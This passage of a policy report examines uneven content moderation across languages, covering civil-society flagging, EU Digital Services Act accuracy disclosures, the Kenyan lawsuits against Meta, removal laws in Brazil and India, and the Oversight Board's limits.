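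JamiiForums relies mainly on foundations and government aid agencies, so its growth is uncertain. In January 2025 it began planning a project for Uganda, where people it interviewed wanted forums in Luganda. Running those forums with Ugandan staff would test whether the method works outside the country where its founders built their reputation.

### Local rules

TikTok has adapted its rules to local conditions more than its staffing. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three groups of countries, later merged two of the groups, and varied its rules on nudity, violence and animal cruelty between groups. But its moderators still often reviewed posts from countries they didn't know well.

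Local rules can protect legitimate posts. A Kenyan moderator told Elswah that TikTok allowed videos of women dancing bare-breasted and covered in red ochre at cultural festivals, which a uniform ban on nudity would remove. But local rules also banned videos from Gulf countries that showed women in short sleeves, and Elswah and colleagues warn that such rules can also suppress political posts.

A platform can use local knowledge to understand a post without letting local norms decide what people may say. For example, an Igbo speaker can explain a threat to a reviewer who applies the same rule as every other reviewer. Some local changes to the rules are also worth making, but their effect on people with little power is a better test than their popularity. Tamil users said American platforms left up caste-based harassment because the platforms' policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic.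 Adding caste would extend an existing protection to people the policy writers had overlooked, whereas the short-sleeves rule restricts the women it applies to.

### Flagging by local organisations

Some civil society groups can report urgent posts directly to platform staff, and a few run helplines for users. This could add local knowledge quickly without the company hiring anyone, but only if its staff answer. In the Internews review of Meta's scheme, reports from Ethiopia sometimes went unanswered for months. According to Elswah and colleagues, layoffs in the teams that handle abuse have since made these channels less certain.

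Flagging also favours places with well-organised groups. North Africa has a strong network of them, but many countries elsewhere do not. The *Kenya country report* (2022) by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression campaign group, proposed a national coalition to deal with platforms. A coalition could share the work among its members and might be harder to ignore than a single group, but it would still depend on the companies' willingness to respond. ARTICLE 19's *Bridging the Gap* concluded that social media companies "don't listen to local communities".

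Other local expertise often goes unpaid. Start-ups and small moderation firms told Shahid and colleagues that large companies often wanted their tools and datasets only if they didn't have to pay. Researchers who build these datasets often depend on unpaid help too. A Quechua researcher said volunteers took months to label even part of a collection, and that she couldn't rush people who were helping out of generosity. Other researchers had undergraduates label abuse but couldn't offer them mental health support.

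Paying people properly is possible. Karya, an Indian non-profit that employs disadvantaged people to label data, pays nearly 20 times the local minimum wage.

### What the specialists recommend

Elswah and colleagues recommend that companies find datasets made by native speakers, check their quality and use them. Local experts would then test the tools in each region and repeat the tests as the language changes. This is the best supported of their proposals, given the results from Singapore and Africa. A company would still have to relabel some of the data, because its rules may define hate differently from the datasets.

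They also want moderators to have more than the usual two weeks of training, a direct line to the people who write the rules, and performance targets based on accuracy instead of speed. These changes are plausible but untested. A company could try them in one office and compare its error rates with another office's. Telling users whether software made a decision, and whether it was trained in their language, would cost less and make appeals easier to argue.

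The specialists Shahid and colleagues interviewed put more emphasis on money and access to posts. Researchers in Kenya and Tanzania said they couldn't buy the processors they needed locally and relied on contacts in the United States. Shahid and colleagues suggest funding local research centres and sharing anonymised posts with vetted researchers, as medical companies already do with clinical trial data. Datasets made without such access soon go out of date.

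Some companies use local researchers' work. For example, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added African-language datasets from the research group HausaNLP to its multilingual model Aya. But Elswah and colleagues found that few platforms seem to adopt the word lists and tools that local researchers have built.

### Can platforms cover thousands of languages?

Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and no company will employ a full team for each. Labelling enough posts to start training a classifier is much cheaper. Suppose three people each label the same 5,000 posts, at 100 posts an hour and the $18 an hour that the SEA-Guard team paid. Each person would work 50 hours, and the total would be about $2,700 per language. Recruitment, training and counselling could multiply that cost several times, but it would still be small for a company of Meta's size.

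Training data from one language can also improve moderation in related languages. Training a model on all 15 African languages raised its hate-detection score by 11 points in Zulu and 6 in Xhosa, although it lowered the score in Hausa by 8.

Human review is harder to share, but a small language needs few reviewers. In the Twitter audit, the 3.2% of tweets that classifiers scored highest contained about half of all hateful tweets. With an equally good classifier, moderators for a language with 50,000 posts a day could find about half of the hateful posts by reading 1,600 a day. Three full-time people could do that at 100 posts an hour each. A poorer classifier would require more reviewers, and three people couldn't cope with a sudden crisis. For the smallest languages, a platform could pay speakers to be on call.

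Some of the languages left out have many speakers. SEA-Guard omits Khmer and Lao, the national languages of Cambodia and Laos, because no suitable tests existed. Platforms could cover many more people by starting with languages like these before moving on to the smallest ones.

### Would better detection help censors?

Governments can use many of the same tools to find critics that platforms use to find threats. The AfriHate collection counts some attacks on political groups as hate, including a Yoruba tweet insulting everyone in the All Progressives Congress, Nigeria's governing party. Software trained on such labels could help a government remove insults to the party in power. The researchers warn against automated removal, but they can't stop anyone who downloads the data from using it that way. Labeling political insults separately from ethnic threats would at least make it easier for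 platforms to leave the insults up.

Withholding better tools would not protect critics much, because governments usually have many officials who read the local languages, while platforms often have few or no staff who do. A platform that can't read a post will struggle to judge a government's claim that the post is dangerous. A member of the JamiiForums team told Elswah that the site refuses many official demands to remove posts because its staff understand the context and why officials object.

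However, governments can more easily pressure local staff. Tanzanian authorities repeatedly prosecuted the site's founder, Maxence Melo, and the site risks legal liability if it leaves illegal content up for more than 12 hours. A global platform could reduce this pressure by employing some native speakers abroad and letting staff outside the country make the final decision on government requests.

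## What can laws, courts and independent review bodies do?

The most detailed legal duties on language apply in the European Union, whose languages already have more moderators than most. Governments elsewhere have mostly pressed platforms to take down particular posts faster, which does little for people whose language nobody at the company can read. A lawsuit in Kenya could go further, because the plaintiffs want a court to make Meta hire moderators who know the relevant languages.

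### Language duties in the European Union

Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must report twice a year how many people it assigns to moderation in each official language, and what linguistic expertise they have. For its automated tools, it must report indicators of accuracy "broken down by each official language of the Member States". The Act also requires it to assess each year the risks its service creates, taking regional and linguistic differences into account, and to publish its terms in the official languages of the countries where it operates.

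None of these provisions sets a minimum number of moderators or a maximum error rate. A platform with one Maltese moderator meets the reporting duty by disclosing that number. The European Commission could still decide that one person is too few to control a serious risk, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The accuracy figures could be the most useful part of the law, since outsiders have no other regular source for them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* found in May 2026 that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages in the first reports to use the Commission's common template.

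| Platform | Accuracy figures broken down by | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | Country | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | Country | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | Country | 86% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | Neither | 96% | 93% |

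The study contradicts itself on LinkedIn, which it later describes as having reported by country. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts and used the country as a substitute. Country is a poor substitute here. A figure for Latvia, for example, combines posts in Latvian with posts in Russian, which a large minority there speaks, so good results in Russian could hide bad ones in Latvian.

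Even the overall figures are hard to believe as a comparison between platforms. YouTube's recall would mean that its software catches fewer than two in every thousand violations, while X's would mean that it misses almost none. Outside tests of hate speech on X suggest that it misses more. The companies probably measured recall on very different sets of posts, and a platform that counts mostly spam will get a much better result than one that counts threats and insults.

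Facebook's numbers are the most informative because they show how many violations its software misses. The software's overall accuracy rounds to 100%, but its recall is 52%, so by Facebook's own measurement it missed nearly half of the violations. A regulator should therefore pay more attention to recall than to accuracy.

Recall is also the hardest figure to produce for a small language, because somebody has to find the violations that the software missed. Meta had three Latvian reviewers in the first half of 2025, so its Latvian figure may depend on a small number of posts. Sample sizes and margins of error would show how reliable that figure is.

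Platforms must also send the Commission a record of each moderation decision that restricts a user's post or account. The eight platforms sent 630 million of these in the second half of 2025, and anyone can search them in a public database. But platforms do not have to record a post's language, as Papaevangelou and Votta point out, so nobody can use the database to check whether platforms remove more posts in Greek than in Danish. The country field doesn't help either, because nearly all the decisions the two researchers studied applied across the whole EU.

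The database also often differs from the reports. YouTube reported about 30 million decisions made on its own initiative under its rules for users' posts, but the database contains only about 170,000. X reported 388,095 actions in response to notices of illegal content, and the database contains none of them. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. Adding a language field would be worthwhile, but researchers could not rely on it until the companies recorded their decisions consistently.

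In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million on X. It found that X's paid blue check marks misled users about who had been verified, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. These findings did not directly concern language, but access to data matters for the language gap because independent researchers cannot repeat something like the removal audit in Greek or Romanian without a large sample of posts.

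### Do these duties help people outside Europe?

Reports on moderation in European languages help people outside Europe most where they speak one of those languages. If a report showed that Meta's tools caught only a small share of rule-breaking posts in Portuguese, Brazilians could use that figure in their dealings with Meta. French results would be somewhat useful in Senegal, and English results in Kenya, although a tool tested on posts from Paris may do worse on posts from Dakar.

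Speakers of other languages get much less. Hausa, with tens of millions of speakers, appears in none of the reports that follow the template, though all of them include Maltese, which has about half a million. The act protects people in the EU whatever language they use, so a Hausa speaker in Germany can complain about a removal. The platform may not decide that complaint by software alone, but no rule requires the person deciding it to be able to read Hausa.

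The act similarly gives researchers access to data only for studying risks within the EU. Someone studying Arabic or Turkish posts in Germany may therefore qualify, but someone studying Amharic posts in Ethiopia would struggle to.

More hopefully, other countries might copy the European rules, or companies might find it simpler to apply them everywhere. Trujillo and colleagues mention this "Brussels effect" as a reason why the quality of the European reports matters beyond Europe. Extending the reports would cost little for a company that already counts its moderators by language, but there is less reason to expect it to hire more moderators. Taiwan's identity checks on advertisers pushed some scam advertisements onto users in other countries. A company with a fixed moderation budget could likewise meet European demands by spending less on languages that no regulator asks about.

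### The moderators' cases in Kenya

Former moderators brought two of the three main lawsuits against Meta in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a South African who reviewed posts at Sama's office in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Motaung alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support. After Sama announced that it would stop moderating, more than 180 of its moderators sued in March 2023. They allege unfair dismissal and say Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

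The larger group wants $1.6 billion in compensation (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). Its members say that moderators in Kenya earned about $2.20 an hour while those in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One says that on his first day he had to watch a video of militants in Nigeria killing five men. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say professionals were available to look after moderators' mental health.

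Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it is an American company with an Irish subsidiary and did not employ the moderators. The labour court disagreed in February 2023, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. In the second case, a judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts using Facebook's software. The court ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care while the case continued. Mediation failed, and in December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

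In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go ahead in Kenya. Meta tried to take the question to the Supreme Court, but a labour court judge refused to suspend the second case in the meantime, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*.

Progress since then has been slow. Capital FM (2026) reported that rulings due in both cases on 12 February 2026 were postponed. The court had joined the two cases by April, when it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination. The moderators dispute her sworn statement, including its claim that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (Capital Business, 2026) adds that the court refused to throw out Motaung's amended claim and that the main hearing did not yet have a date. In November, The Oversight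 Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

A victory for the moderators could improve moderation in Amharic or Somali, but only indirectly, because a company that must pay and treat moderators properly is more likely to keep experienced ones. It would also make small-language teams more expensive, which strengthens the case for replacing them with software. Switching to software might not end the disputes, since in August 2026 another 30 former Sama workers sued Sama and Meta, this time largely over labelling disturbing material to train AI.

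### The Ethiopia case

In the third lawsuit, the plaintiffs argue that Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts during the war in Ethiopia and that Meta failed to moderate them. Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group, filed it in December 2022. Meareg's father was murdered in Ethiopia after Facebook users accused him of supporting Tigrayan forces. Facebook users also falsely linked Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, to those forces, and he says he can't safely return to Ethiopia.

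They want Meta to stop hateful posts from going viral and to employ enough moderators who have the necessary language skills and local knowledge. They also want a fund for victims, which Nothias puts at 1.6 billion. The title of allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* gives a higher figure.

Meta asked the High Court to dismiss the case, arguing that the harm happened outside Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. The court refused in April 2025. Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) explains that the judge found the connection between Meta's conduct and Kenya too disputed to settle without a trial. The judge also sent the case to a bench of at least three judges because it raises new constitutional questions, including whether a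 platform can be liable when its AI systems amplify harmful posts, and whether those systems breach the constitution's guarantee of equality by treating some regions worse than others.

That last question makes the case unusually relevant to uneven enforcement, because a Kenyan court could decide that neglecting some regions is unlawful discrimination. The European rules, by contrast, deal with language mainly through reporting requirements.

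The court is still a long way from deciding the case. Meta sought permission to appeal immediately after the ruling, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). On 11 November 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reported that the court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence the next day, almost four years after the case began. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, which is eager for outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side.

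Compensation will be difficult to win because the victims have to connect particular posts to particular acts of violence. It may be easier to prove that Meta had too few people who could read the posts, since that depends on the company's staffing records. A trial could also make those records public. Even if the claimants win, they might struggle to enforce an order against a company that says it has no employees or infrastructure in Kenya.

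The ruling could also make companies that hire local moderators easier to sue than those that hire none, if other courts reason in the same way. Gathimba writes that the court's jurisdiction rested on Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi being open when the case began. The labour court's reasoning avoids much of this problem, because a platform can't sell advertising in Kenya without doing business there.

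### Laws that make platforms remove posts

Brazil has pushed platforms harder than most countries in the Global South. Under a 2014 law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it ignored a court order to remove it. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that this gave people too little protection. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they leave it up after a complaint, and for systemic failures to act against the most serious kinds, such as incitement to terrorism or racism. For defamation, a platform is still liable only if it ignores a court order, which gives some protection to people who criticise politicians.

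Brazil can enforce rules on platforms because it is a large market. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked X nationwide after the company defied orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X returned in October after it complied, appointed a representative and paid its fines. Many of the orders were secret, so the public could not judge whether they were justified. A country with a hundredth of Brazil's users could also block X, but the company would have less reason to comply.

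It is less clear that the pressure has improved routine enforcement. The 2025 decision presumes that platforms are responsible for illegal paid advertisements, and separate rules cover election disinformation. Facebook still accepted more than half of the advertisements in Amnesty International's Brazilian test in August 2026.

Liability also changes which mistakes a company prefers. If it can be sued for leaving up an illegal post but faces no penalty for removing a harmless one, it has a reason to remove anything doubtful. Many more posts are doubtful in a language that its reviewers and software handle poorly than in one it moderates well, so the same law could lead to far more wrongful removals there.

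India gives more of this power to the government. Officials can order platforms to block posts on grounds such as national security and public order, without going to court first, and the orders are confidential. Employees of a company that disobeys can face up to seven years in prison. Since 2021 large platforms have also had to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can be held criminally responsible. In February 2026 the government cut the time platforms have to comply with removal orders from 36 hours to three.

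India's response to the farmers' protests of 2021 shows how such powers can silence critics. On 1 February, Twitter blocked about 250 accounts and posts in India on the government's orders, including the accounts of The Caravan, an investigative magazine, and of a group representing the protesters. Twitter restored them within hours, saying that the posts were newsworthy free speech. After the government threatened it with prosecution, Twitter acted against more than 500 accounts, but said that none of them belonged to journalists, news organisations, activists or politicians.

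The government said some of the posts were inflammatory, and many had used a hashtag accusing the prime minister of planning a genocide of farmers. A platform might have had good reason to remove some of them, but that does not justify blocking a magazine's entire account in India. Because the orders were confidential, the magazine had little chance to answer the accusation before Twitter blocked its account.

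Platforms have only three hours to comply, so they can do little to check an official's description of a post in Manipuri or Santali unless somebody on duty reads the language. India requires platforms to make their rules available in any of its 22 officially recognised languages, but not to have moderators for each. The law therefore lets officials get posts removed quickly in languages in which users still can't reliably get abuse taken down.

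Courts can limit these powers. In March 2026 Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down "fake news" offences in the country's cybercrime law, calling them "akin to unguided missiles, and likely to net innocent citizens". The Committee to Protect Journalists reported the ruling in *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026) and objected to other parts of the law that the court upheld. In July the High Court removed a government committee's power to block websites and apps, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026). Kenya's courts are limiting the government's control over speech while also considering whether Meta removed too little content.

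A government could require every large platform to publish its moderator numbers and error rates for each language widely spoken in the country, and to let independent researchers check them. Nigeria, for example, could require this for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A government can seek better moderation this way without giving officials the power to remove posts. Countries that made the same demand together would have more leverage than any of them alone.

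### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond to the Board's broader recommendations, but it may reject them. The Board can't hire an Igbo reviewer or set Meta's staffing levels. Its money comes from a trust that Meta funds.

The Board reports that by the end of 2025, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. That figure covers every subject, not only language, and includes unfinished work. The individual recommendations on language show more clearly what the Board can achieve.

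Meta has often agreed to translate or rewrite its rules, or to study its moderation. It translated its public rules into Punjabi after a 2021 case about a wrongly removed post criticising India's government. It also commissioned the review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation and narrowed its ban on the word "shaheed". But it refused to provide its internal guidance in the languages moderators work in. After the Nigerian case, the Oversight Board asked for better detection of unsupported languages and better routing of posts that mix languages, but Igbo would still have had no regular reviewers even if Meta had fully complied.

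The Board came closest to addressing staffing in a December 2021 case about Ethiopia. Gathimba recalls the Board noting that Ethiopians relied on Facebook for news of the war because the country's media hardly covered the affected areas. The Board asked Meta to commission an independent review of how people had used its platforms to spread hate in Ethiopia, including whether the company's language capacity was adequate. Meta at first promised only to consider whether such a review was feasible, whereas a court could have ordered it to hand over the staffing figures.

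The Board has been most useful in getting facts out of Meta. Without its inquiries, the public would probably not know that Meta left Igbo out of routine review, or how few Urdu speakers checked for wrongful removals. These details explain particular mistakes better than anything in the company's regular reports.

Meta's Oversight Board can't correct many mistakes itself because it decides only a few dozen cases a year, while Facebook alone recorded 184 million own-initiative moderation decisions in the EU in six months. The Board also hears little from some of the worst-served regions. In 2021, only about 2% of the appeals it received came from sub-Saharan Africa. Its caseload doesn't include people who have never heard of it or who gave up after Meta rejected their first appeal.

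Under the Digital Services Act, Europeans can also take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body approved by a national regulator. The body's rulings don't bind the platform, but the system covers TikTok, YouTube and X as well as Meta. Nigerians have no equivalent if TikTok removes a post, and can turn only to the Oversight Board if Facebook does.

The Board could make more use of its access to Meta. Whenever it takes a case in a low-resource language, it could ask how many reviewers Meta has for that language and how often their decisions are wrong, then publish the answers and ask again a year later. Meta can refuse to answer, but if the Board published the refusal, regulators and courts would at least know which records to demand.
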